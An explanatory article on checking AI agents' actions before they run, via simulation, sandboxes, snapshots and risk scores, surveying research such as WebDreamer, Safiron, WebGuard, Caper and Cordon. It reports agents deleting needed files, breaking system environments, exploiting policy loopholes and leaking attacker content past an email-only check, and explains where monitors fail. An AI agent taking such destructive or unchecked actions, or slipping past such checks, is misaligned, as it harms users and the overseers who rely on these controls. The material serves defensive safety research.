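# Simulating an AI agent's actions before they run and scoring their risk in real time

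## What it means to simulate an agent's action and score its risk

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools or a device. Most current agents run on a language model. They can delete files, send messages and spend money, and some of these actions are irreversible. One proposed safeguard checks each action after the agent chooses it and before it runs. The safeguard predicts the action's outcome, scores that outcome for risk, and allows the action only if the score is acceptable.

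Control engineers used a version of this idea in the 1990s for industrial software they could not fully verify. Its use on language-model agents is much more recent.

### How an agent acts

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as the text of a web page or the output of a command, and chooses an action, such as a click or a shell command. The environment changes in response, the agent receives a new observation, and it chooses again. The sequence of observations and actions in one run of a task is called a trajectory.

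*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this loop for agents that browse the web. The environment is in some state *s*, and an action *a* moves it to a new state *T(s, a)*. The agent never sees *s*, only an observation of part of it. This matters for safety because an agent on a server sees the output of the commands it has run, but may have no way of knowing that another department depends on a certain folder. A check that receives only the agent's observations lacks the same information.

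Most safety filters for language models were designed for chatbots, whose output is text for a person to read. Programs such as LlamaGuard and WildGuard sort prompts and responses into categories of harmful content. An agent's output is an action on an outside system, so its filter has a different job, as Lin, Yu and colleagues argue in *DreamGuard* (2026). Someone who reads a dangerous instruction can still decide not to follow it, but an agent's command takes effect when it runs. Harm is also harder to judge from wording, because it depends on the system the command runs on. A delete command that safely clears a folder of temporary files would be disastrous in a folder that holds the customer database.

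Sometimes harm comes from a sequence of actions rather than any single one. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to that folder. Each operation looks routine, but together they make a confidential document public.

Gu and colleagues point out that a single shopping site offers many actions that a user cannot easily reverse, such as submitting an order or creating an account. When a search program reaches a dead end on a test copy of a website, it can reset the site and replay its steps up to an earlier point. An agent cannot reset a live website, so it has to work out the consequences of these actions beforehand or act without knowing them.

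### The check, step by step

Suppose an administrator tells an agent to free disk space on a company server. The agent finds a large folder of old logs and proposes deleting it. This would complete the task immediately, but it would also make a later audit impossible, because those logs are the only record of who did what on the server. This example expands on one in *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guardrail that relies on a language model's predictions. A check like the one described above would handle the proposal in five steps.

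1. The agent proposes an action, here a command that deletes the log folder. Nothing has run yet.
2. A simulator predicts the outcome. It may be a sandbox, meaning an isolated copy of the server on which the command really runs, or a world model, meaning a model that predicts how the environment will change if the agent takes a given action. Here the prediction is that the disk will have plenty of room and that no record of last year's activity will remain.
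3. A scorer rates the risk. A risk score is a number for the estimated likelihood of harm, for its severity, or for both. Say that in this case it is the likelihood of serious harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the scorer returns 0.6.
4. A rule decides. The simplest rule compares the score *r* with a threshold *τ* and lets the action run when *r* ≤ *τ*. With a threshold of 0.2 the deletion does not run, and the agent has to propose something else or wait for a person to decide.
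5. The cycle repeats. Once an action has run, the agent and the check receive the real result, and the next prediction starts from there.

(The figures 0.6 and 0.2 are invented.)

Engineers have long used the fifth step in model predictive control. A controller simulates each candidate action over a fixed number of steps, called the prediction horizon, then executes only the first step of the best plan, observes the result, and plans again. Observing the result after every action keeps errors from piling up, because a wrong prediction about one step doesn't carry over into the predictions for later ones. But when an action is irreversible, the prediction made before it has to be good enough, because observing the result comes too late to help. The log folder, for example, is already gone by the time the check receives the real result.

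Chen and colleagues warn against treating the second and third steps as one, because predicting a state is different from predicting a risk. A simulator could correctly forecast that the folder will disappear and free 40 gigabytes without indicating that this is harmful. To recognize the harm, the scorer needs the information that the company keeps logs for its auditors.

WebDreamer, a program built by Gu and colleagues, illustrates the separation because it simulates and scores actions without assessing risk. It simulates the candidate actions, then has a language model score each simulated outcome as completing the task (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). It averages each action's scores over several simulations and executes the highest-scoring action. Deleting the logs would presumably score 1.0, because the scorer checks for task completion and not for harm. A safety check can use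 the same simulator, but it needs a scorer that looks for harm and a rule for blocking actions.

### Reactive and predictive guardrails

A guardrail is a component outside the agent that checks the agent's actions and can stop them. Chen and colleagues distinguish reactive guardrails, which evaluate an action by how it looks in the current state, from predictive guardrails, which evaluate it by its predicted consequences.

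A reactive guardrail that checks the disk-space agent's command would find little wrong with it. The agent has permission to delete the folder, the files are old, and the administrator asked for more space. A predictive guardrail predicts what state the server will be in afterwards, so it at least has a chance of detecting that the records will be missing. Chen and colleagues report a similar case that they observed. An agent setting up a Python project might change the version of Python in the machine's base environment to get the code running. This looks like a harmless upgrade and fixes the immediate problem, but it breaks the package managers and system services that depend on the old version, and the repair can require reinstalling the system.

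A reactive guardrail would also stop the log deletion if someone had given it a rule against deleting logs, and checking such a rule takes less compute than running a simulation. The reason to use prediction is therefore to catch harms that nobody thought to write a specific rule for. A predictive guardrail still needs a definition of harm, but the definition can be more general, such as "keep the server auditable" instead of a list of protected folders.

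Immediate and delayed harm differ in when the damage appears. Leaking a password does its damage as soon as the action runs. Delayed harm appears later, often after further actions that also look innocent. The deleted logs are slightly harder to classify, because the records vanish immediately but nobody is harmed until an auditor needs them. Chen and colleagues would still count the deletion as a long-term risk, because it meets two of their criteria. It makes future problems harder to detect, and it leaves people less able to review, audit or correct what happened.

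Predictive guardrails are supposed to help most with delayed harm, though they can also catch immediate harm. Chen and colleagues regard them as a complement to reactive guardrails, not a replacement.

A prediction has to reach far enough ahead to show whether an action will make harm unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. A system that waits for signs of falling will detect them too late. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so the system must keep it out of every state from which no later action can prevent the fall. The same reasoning makes the log example more tractable. The audit may be six months away, and no simulator will forecast a company's operations that far ahead. But if no backup exists, the deletion cannot be undone, and a check only has to recognise that nothing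 the agent does later could restore the records.

Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes a small experiment that compares the two approaches directly. A robot had to reach the end of a corridor where five other robots were wandering about. It carried a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which it updated every half second with the actual positions of nearby robots, and it assumed that they would keep going straight unless they met an obstacle. It travelled slightly further than a purely reactive robot and needed more computation, but the likelihood that another robot came within its safety radius fell to zero.

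In a follow-up, two robots with the same simulator approached each other head-on. They passed without trouble in four runs out of five. In the other run, each robot wrongly predicted that the other would hold its course, both turned the same way, and they briefly blocked each other. A corridor is easy to simulate and there were very few trials, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well prediction works on a company server. It does illustrate that the benefit of prediction depends on having a roughly correct model of everyone else.

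### Checking at run time and testing before release

The more familiar use of simulation in safety work is to test a system before anyone relies on it. Roboticists routinely develop control programs in a simulator before moving to real robots. Winfield contrasts this with his own robot, which ran a simulator inside itself while it worked, and notes that the literature had relatively few examples of that. Developers of language-model agents use simulation in both ways. ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate the agent's tools, is an example of testing before release.

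A test before release, which can take all night, runs an agent through many scenarios and estimates how often it does something harmful. But the testers have to think of the scenarios, and they have probably never heard of this particular company or its auditors. A check at run time examines one action on the actual server, so it can in principle take local facts into account. But the agent has to wait for the check, which doesn't estimate how the agent behaves in general.

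Simulating actions makes an agent noticeably slower. On three test websites, Gu and colleagues measured average task times of 68 to 88 seconds for an agent that acted without simulating. WebDreamer took 179 to 234 seconds, or roughly two to three times as long. A search program that actually tried out the different paths was much slower still, at 749 to 972 seconds.

The two uses also depend on each other, because a run-time check is software that can fail, and someone has to test it before trusting it with a server.

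### Earlier forms of the idea

An early version appears in the Simplex architecture for control software, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). It lets a new and complicated controller run a plant while a simple, trusted one stands ready to take over. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, states the rule for the complicated controller's commands: reject any command that might lead to instability, and give the rest the benefit of the doubt. His real-world example of the same principle is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within limits that a second, simpler controller, derived from the much older 747, can handle. (An aircraft needs that second controller because it can't stop in mid-air and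 ask for advice. An agent that is clearing out a disk usually can.)

In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*, Winfield (2014) calls a robot's simulator a "consequence engine" and reports that it simulated about 30 possible next actions every half second. It ran alongside the robot's ordinary controller and could only veto actions. The designer decided what counted as a bad outcome.

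Shielding brought the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues either gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards, and it interferes only where safety requires it. But someone must first supply a formal safety rule and a simplified, cautious model of the environment. Researchers are still working on that requirement, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns the model from data.

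World models also come from reinforcement learning, where researchers had trained them on settings such as Atari games, which have well-defined rules and a small, fixed set of actions. The web has neither, but Gu and colleagues proposed that a language model has learned enough about websites to predict, in a sentence or two, what a click will change. With GPT-4o as the world model, their WebDreamer agent had a higher success rate than an agent that did not simulate on three sets of web tasks: 23.6% compared with 17.6%, 37.0% with 26.0%, and 25.0% with 20.2%. WebDreamer worked best when it simulated only one step ahead.

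This move made the approach much more general but gave up the guarantee. If the model behind a shield is sound, one can prove that the shield keeps the system within its safety rule. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a language model's guess at what will happen to a server, so the case for checks that depend on such guesses has to come from experiments.

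## Choosing which actions to check and defining harm

Before a guardrail can score a predicted outcome, someone has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable. The scorer also needs the facts that make them unacceptable, such as the fact that the auditors need the logs.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests agents on requests that look legitimate and have the user's approval, but carrying them out would break the organisation's policy because of facts the agent can't see. The models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases.

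### Turning a written policy into rules

Organisations mostly write their policies in prose, but a program needs conditions it can check. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives an example from a car. The written policy is that when the air conditioning goes on, the system must close any window that is more than 20% open. A language model converts this into a rule made up of a tool that reads the window positions, a pattern that picks out the relevant fields, a comparison ("greater than"), a limit (20) and a required action for each match. If the four windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10% open, the agent must close the first two.

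A rule for the log folder could likewise block any command that deletes a log less than seven years old if no backup exists. A predictive guardrail can apply a simpler rule to the predicted state and check whether at least one copy of each of those logs survives. This check also covers overwriting the folder or reformatting the disk, which a rule about delete commands would miss.

Language models can do much of the work of translating written policies into checkable rules. *QuadSentinel* (2025) describes a system that splits a policy book into yes-or-no statements and logical rules before the agent starts work, so experts have time to correct them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports that, on a medical benchmark, automatic translation covered substantially more of the source text than earlier hand-written rules.

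Rules that cover more of the text can still be wrong. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a translator can drop a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support or misstate a condition. Ideally, the rules and the text would agree about every action in every situation the agent could reach, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), nobody can check this directly because the text is ambiguous.

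### Missing and vague rules

The software that enforces a policy cannot infer the intended condition if the policy omits it, so the designer has to choose what happens to an action that no rule covers. Allowing the action keeps the agent useful, while blocking it is safer but causes more interruptions.

Rules can also improve with use. *AutoSpec* (2026) starts with rules written by experts, such as a ban on the command that erases an entire disk, and revises them using actions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. This suits mistakes that recur and do limited damage, but it helps less with the log folder, because the company may not learn that it needed the rule until the logs are gone.

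Vague rules cause a different problem. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) studies it in a benchmark of simulated customer service, where an airline's policy forbids changing a basic economy flight. The policy doesn't mention cancelling the booking and making a new one, which has the same effect and uses two permitted actions. Some agents took this route and others refused, and Cao considers both choices defensible.

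Cao sorts such gaps into five kinds:

- The policy is silent on a whole situation.
- It covers the topic but omits a boundary case.
- Two clear rules conflict.
- A rule depends on a concept that the policy never defines.
- Each rule is clear alone, but the policy doesn't settle whether an agent may apply them in sequence.

Such gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Three models attempted each task four times and succeeded on 37% of attempts at those seven tasks and 51% of attempts at the rest. GPT-5 was the strongest of the three on the unaffected tasks, at 64.5%, but dropped the most, to 32.1% on the affected ones. Cao concludes that the scores partly measured whether a model happened to interpret the text as the annotator did. A guardrail using the same text would also have to rely on guesswork to fill these gaps.

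The benchmark's retail policy also had two gaps, but neither affected any result. Once an agent modifies an order, the order's status changes and the tools reject further modifications, so the agent can't act on the doubtful reading of the policy. This suggests building simple rules into the tools. But the airline policy was both more complicated and less strictly enforced by its tools, so comparing the two domains can't separate the effects of these differences.

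### A single action, a plan or a trajectory

A guardrail can check one action at a time, a whole plan before the agent starts, or the trajectory so far. Checking single actions is simplest, but it misses harm that builds up over several routine-looking steps, such as the leak through a shared folder described earlier.

*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) argues for checking the plan. At that point the agent has listed all the actions it intends to take but hasn't started, so a guardrail can look for risks that span several steps while they are all still avoidable. The argument applies only to agents that write a full plan, and many instead choose each action after seeing the result of the last. Even an agent with a plan may abandon it when something unexpected happens, so checks are still needed during the run.

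The guardrail Safiron is a language model with 8 billion parameters. A separate adapter first converts plans from different agent systems into one format. Safiron then labels each plan harmless or risky, classifies the type of risk and generates a short explanation.

Harmful plans are rare and seldom public, so Huang and colleagues built a program called AuraGen to manufacture them. It first has a language model write a harmless request and a plan for carrying it out. It then inserts a risk in one of four ways:

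- It changes a single action.
- It replaces several consecutive actions.
- It cuts the plan off partway and adds a harmful ending.
- It inserts a harmful detour but keeps the original last step, so that the task still appears to finish normally.

A second model rates the result on five criteria, including whether the later steps still make sense after the change, and a filter discards weak examples. This produced about 20,000 training examples.

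Huang and colleagues trained Safiron first on labelled examples and then with reinforcement learning. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, and one that recognised a risky plan but named the wrong type of risk earned 0.5. The mix of training examples mattered more than their number. The team settled on four harmful plans for each harmless one, and increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 10,000 at a fixed ratio improved results only slightly.

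Safiron was tested on 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans that human reviewers had approved. The table shows accuracy, recall (which the paper calls "harmful detection precision") and the false positive rate, here the share of harmless plans flagged. The last column is calculated from the other two and the size of the test set.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
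| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | about 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | about 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | about 31% |
| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | about 7% |

GPT-5's recall was nearly perfect because it flagged nearly everything. Safiron did far better on harmless plans, but it was trained on data from AuraGen, which inserted risks in the same four ways as the people who built the test. This gave it an advantage over the general-purpose models, which had no such training. Safiron was also weaker at explaining the risks it detected, naming the right type in 65% of the cases it caught.

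About 40% of the test plans were risky, surely a much higher share than in ordinary use. If one plan in a thousand were harmful, a false positive rate of 7% would mean about 70 false alarms for each harmful plan caught.

A smaller test used only 100 plans for each of two multi-agent systems. Human experts wrote the harmful changes, and Safiron with its adapter still classified over 90% of plans correctly.

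Safiron classifies the plan as written without simulating any actions, so it would probably accept "delete old logs to free space" unless the plan mentioned that no other copy exists.

### Sorting actions by reversibility, severity and reach

Simulating every action would be slow, and most actions don't need it. One way to choose which actions to simulate is to ask first whether anyone could undo them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, which the examples below apply to the disk-space agent.

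| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Run | List folder sizes |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Run, then notify | Delete a private file that it has backed up |
| R2 | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Remove a program that it can download again |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Revoke a colleague's access |
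| R4 | Nobody can undo or compensate for it | Never run without explicit authorisation | Delete the only copy of the logs |

R1 requires that the earlier state exist in full somewhere, that the agent have the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and that no outsider have seen or acted on the changed state. A complete backup of the logs would not be enough if only the storage team could restore it.

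Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call. They put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4, so a check that skipped R0 tools would skip most of the list. But these labels are drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher, and six were lower.

Reading data can also be risky if a later action could send it out of the system. Waghmare and Sufi therefore raise any action that can send data out to R4 if the agent has already read data in that session, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested this rule on recorded runs from earlier benchmarks, which included 29 successful attacks where they could identify the responsible action. The rule would have stopped that action in all 29 attacks, compared with 18 for a rule that only checked writes. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating a visit to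 a web page as a way for data to leak.

They also tested whether undoing an action works. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. In another, an agent created a database table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had at the start, but it also deleted the added row. An undo command is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe to run unsupervised.

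Reversibility doesn't measure how bad the harm is or how many people it reaches. A wrong payment that the bank later refunds can still leave someone short of rent. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) combines reversibility with reach and privilege in a scale from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6. An irreversible action that affects only the current user is L3, one that reaches another party or a shared resource is L4, and one that gives someone new access is L5. The worst action sets the grade for the whole trajectory, and L6 is for a chain of harmful actions that get worse.

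The scale revealed a leak that a yes-or-no measure had missed. After a defence removed the agent's email tool, the benchmark's rate of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero. In one run, however, the agent passed the attacker's content along by inviting the attacker to a calendar event. The benchmark checked for an email, so it counted the run as a successful defence, but Owiredu-Ashley's program graded it L4.

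Three language models that graded the same runs mostly agreed with the program, but they rated every L6 chain as L4. They identified the worst single step but missed the escalation. The scale also counts only actions that serve an attacker's goal. Deleting the logs would presumably rate L0 because the administrator asked for more space, so a check for honest mistakes would need a different rule for which actions count.

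### How well models recognise risky actions

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested whether models can assign actions to such classes. Trained annotators explored real websites for up to an hour each and labelled what a click or other action would do:

- SAFE actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without posting it.
- LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on that user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
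- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible effects, or may affect other people or carry legal, financial or ethical risk. Sending an email and deleting an account are both HIGH.

The dataset has 4,939 actions from 193 websites. Without special training, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each caught fewer than 60% of the HIGH actions on every test set. Versions that reasoned at length before answering tended to be more accurate overall, but they did no better on HIGH actions and often did worse.

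Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on part of the dataset, which raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and its recall on HIGH actions from 20% to 76%. The trained model caught 90% of HIGH actions on new websites of a kind it had seen in training, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, a kind it had not seen. Zheng and colleagues consider catching even 95% of risky actions too low where money or legal commitments are involved, because one in 20 would get through.

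Among the remaining errors, models often marked a "Checkout" button HIGH, although on many sites it only opens the next page. They also flagged individual fields of a passport application, even though nothing takes effect until the agent clicks "Submit". In both cases the models had a clear definition of HIGH but were wrong about what the action would do. Zheng and colleagues suggest that better world models of websites could help, which supports predicting an action's outcome before classifying it.

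### Combining several kinds of harm into one score

Classes are coarse, and an action can be risky in several ways at once. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) describes a framework that produces a single number. A language model identifies the relevant circumstances, called contexts, and the kinds of risk that apply, called dimensions. It then gives each pairing of a context *c* with a dimension *d* a score *s* between 0 and 1. The paper defines *s* only as a "quantified risk value", without separating likelihood from severity.

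Each dimension has a weight *u*, and within a dimension each context has a weight *p*, with the *p* values adding up to 1. The total is the gamma score:

γ = Σ_d *u_d* × (Σ_c *p_c|d* × *s_c,d*)

Dividing gamma by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 puts it on a scale from 0 to 100. In a sample policy, the system approves actions that score below 30, takes precautions with those between 30 and 60, and refers any higher ones to a person.

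Consider accountability in the disk-space example. Suppose there are two contexts: no backup exists (*s* = 1.0, *p* = 0.8), and the administrator asked for more space (*s* = 0.5, *p* = 0.2). The score for accountability is then 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. With invented scores for four other dimensions, the result depends heavily on the weights:

| Dimension | Score | Equal weights | Weights set with audits in mind |
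|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Security | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fairness | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gamma (0–100)** | | **44** | **67** |

The sample policy would require precautions with the first set of weights and human review with the second. Averaging can hide a serious risk among irrelevant dimensions. For example, adding five more dimensions unrelated to deleting files, each with a score of 0 and a weight of 1, would lower the equal-weight result to 22, and the policy would approve the deletion automatically. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread. That figure would be high here, so a designer could use it to trigger a review, but the sample cut-offs use only gamma.

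People can correct the scores. When the system is uncertain, for instance because the scores conflict or it has no record of a similar action, it asks an open-ended question and uses the answer to adjust the scores, weights or precautions. It stores the result and reuses it for similar actions. An operator can inspect, edit or delete what it has stored.

There is little evidence for any particular set of weights. Satta Chiris and Mishra compared 11 governance frameworks and found accountability in all of them and fairness in ten, which is a reason to include those dimensions but doesn't show how much each should count. They suggest, only as an example, giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to those specific to the field and 10% to those specific to the action. In their case study of an agent that signs up for websites, the system produces a score of 58 and asks the user to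 confirm an email address. The case study doesn't test whether other weights would have led to better decisions. That would require comparing how well different weights separate harmful actions from the rest in a set with known outcomes.

### Why the agent shouldn't be the only judge

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether capable agents can apply all these definitions themselves, using 328 risky situations, each presented in three ways. In one situation, similar to the log folder example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

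In the knowledge test, the model judges whether an action is risky from a general description of the situation. In the identification test, it judges this from the actual trajectory, with its commands and outputs. In the execution test, the model takes over as the agent just before the risky step, and it passes only if another language model gives its next actions the top safety score.

All nine models passed at least 98% of the knowledge tests. On average, they passed 78% of the identification tests but only 13% of the execution tests. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was just as large for more capable models and for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because every case in the knowledge and identification tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed them all.

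Tang and colleagues then used the same model as a separate verifier, which reviews each proposed action and sends risky ones back to the agent with a critique. Before the review, another step rewrites the trajectory as a general description, because the models judged general descriptions best. With both additions, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14% to 69% across eight models. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt had already raised it to 45%, so the separate check accounts for less than half of the gain. That is still a substantial improvement, given that the verifier had no information the agent lacked. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same as with the safety instructions alone, but Tang and colleagues measured them on the same risky situations, so the study gives no false positive rate for ordinary work.

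## Trying the action in a copy of the environment

The most direct way to find out what an action will do is to run it where it can't cause damage. A check copies the environment, runs the action in the copy and lists what changed. If the changes are acceptable, they take effect in the real environment; otherwise the check discards the copy.

If the changes are acceptable, the checker can either run the action again on the real system or keep the state that the first run produced. Running it again is simpler, but a program that depends on the time, random numbers or a download may behave differently the second time. Keeping the first result avoids this, as long as nobody has changed the real system in the meantime.

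### Dry runs, transactions and snapshots

Some programs have a dry-run mode, which lists what the program would do without doing it. The file-copying program rsync can list the files it would copy or delete, and the build tool make can print its commands instead of running them. Dry runs are fast, but they show only what the program's developers chose to report. If one of make's commands starts a script, the dry run prints that command but doesn't list any files the script would delete.

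Databases offer transactions, which group changes so that all of them take effect or none do. A check can open a transaction, delete some records, count those that remain and then roll back, which restores the deleted ones. This doesn't work for every command. In the MySQL database, deleting a whole table ends the transaction and makes its changes permanent.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent's files. The prototype lets read-only commands through, blocks a list of destructive ones and copies the workspace before running anything else. If a command fails, the prototype restores the copy, which worked in all 20 attempts. Copying a 250-megabyte workspace raised the time for a software installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of about 39%, although the paper reports an overhead of 14.5%.

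The prototype rolls back only when a command reports an error. Deleting the log folder would succeed without an error, so the prototype would keep the result and discard the copy unless the command was on the blocked list.

Copying everything before each action is also wasteful, because most actions change very little. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured agents that look for software fixes by trying different paths and backtracking. On average, a step changed about 0.005% of the sandbox's files and 12.2% of its memory. Their system, DeltaBox, therefore saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. They compare it with older methods:

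| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Restores files | Restores running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full file copy | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Separate Git working folder | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Yes | No |
| Docker image and restart | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| File-system or disk-volume snapshot (Btrfs, LVM) | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | Yes | No |
| Virtual machine snapshot (Firecracker) | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | No | Yes |
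| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns matter because files and running programs depend on each other. If a check restores only the files, a program that is still running may have contents in memory that no longer exist in those files. The reverse problem occurs when only the program is restored, because the files may have changed since its state was saved. DeltaBox saves and restores both together. Dong and colleagues built it mainly to speed up search and training, but a safety check needs the same operation.

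### The disk-space agent in a copy of the server

Suppose the check takes a snapshot of the company server and runs the agent's delete command in a copy. Comparing the copy with the original snapshot shows that the log folder is gone and 40 gigabytes are free. If the copy includes the running programs, the check can also test whether the server's services still respond.

Running the command in a copy of the environment might also reveal a problem unrelated to the audit. Linux doesn't free the space of a deleted file while a program still has the file open, so if a service has one of the logs open, the command will free less space than the agent expected. The copy would have to include the running service as well as the files to show this.

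The copied environment can't show that auditors will ask for the logs in six months, so the scorer still needs the rule that at least one copy of each recent log must survive. The check can search the server for another copy, but finding none doesn't rule out a backup that the storage team keeps elsewhere.

A snapshot on the same disk also partly defeats the purpose of deleting the logs. It has to keep their data to be able to restore them, so the deletion frees no space until someone discards the snapshot. After that, nobody can undo the deletion. Moving the snapshot to another disk would solve both problems, because the company would then have the backup it lacked.

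### Judging the observed changes

Someone or something has to decide whether the changes are acceptable. One option is to show them to the agent and let it correct itself. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. The team then built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier snapshot.

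Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. The agent, Claude Code, noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes, though the user could still have rejected them. In one of these, a script copied source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be a normal part of deployment.

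On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It also interrupted the user less often, 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without. YoloFS read and wrote a large file at speeds within about 2% of an ordinary file system's.

Another option is to give the decision to a separate judge before the agent sees any result. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a system called Caper that does this for shell commands. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and the container has no network access. Caper handles each command as follows:

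1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command and records what the command does, holding back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted network connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

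The condensed report is important because a full record is mostly noise. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record. The report also has to include changed file contents. Without them, harm in one test rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, because a program that replaced a file's contents with a stub appeared only as a change in file size.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request can lead to harm, such as lost data or a leaked password. YoloFS-Ext, which the team built by extending the hidden-damage tasks of Zhong and colleagues, has 102 dangerous tasks. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command, but in the twin the command runs harmless code. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of safe twins in which the check blocked the command at least once. Claude Code Auto Mode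 is a commercial check that reads the conversation and the command without running anything.

| Check | Tasks ending in harm, SABER | Tasks ending in harm, YoloFS-Ext | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS (agent corrects itself) | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The YoloFS figures count damage that was still in the staging area when the agent finished, so a careful user might have rejected some of it. But they show how much depends on the agent noticing the damage. Only three of the 66 dangerous runs where the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 where it undid nothing.

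YoloFS-Ext favours a check that observes effects, because the dangerous and safe versions differ only in code that the other checks don't see. The gap was smaller on SABER, which a different team designed. There, Caper also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 57.4% with no check to 48.6%, and blocked at least one command in 79% of tasks. Every SABER task contains a hazard, so many of those blocks may have been correct, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often Caper would interrupt ordinary work.

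The judge also has to be able to interpret the report. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker language model as the judge, adding the report cut its false positive rate from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. They ran each task only once, so the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the report helped this model catch more harm.

The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. The language model's decision took a median of 3.2 seconds. The cost of a SABER task rose from 0.6 to 1.9 US cents, mostly because of the language model.

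### Emails, payments and other people's systems

Restoring a snapshot can't undo an email or a payment, because they affect systems that the check doesn't control. Caper therefore cuts off the network and reports the attempted connection. The judge then has a record of the attempt to send something, but not of what the recipient's system would have done with it.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outgoing messages in an outbox and writes its file changes to a shadow copy. The system tracks which data influenced each later action, then checks the files and messages together before releasing either. This can catch an agent that reads a log containing a password, summarises it and puts the summary in a message to colleagues, even though each step looks routine.

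Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in a test before they took effect. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected five only after they took effect and missed 26. The team built the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon tracks, so the perfect score is only weak evidence that it would stop unfamiliar ones. When reviewers approved every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55.

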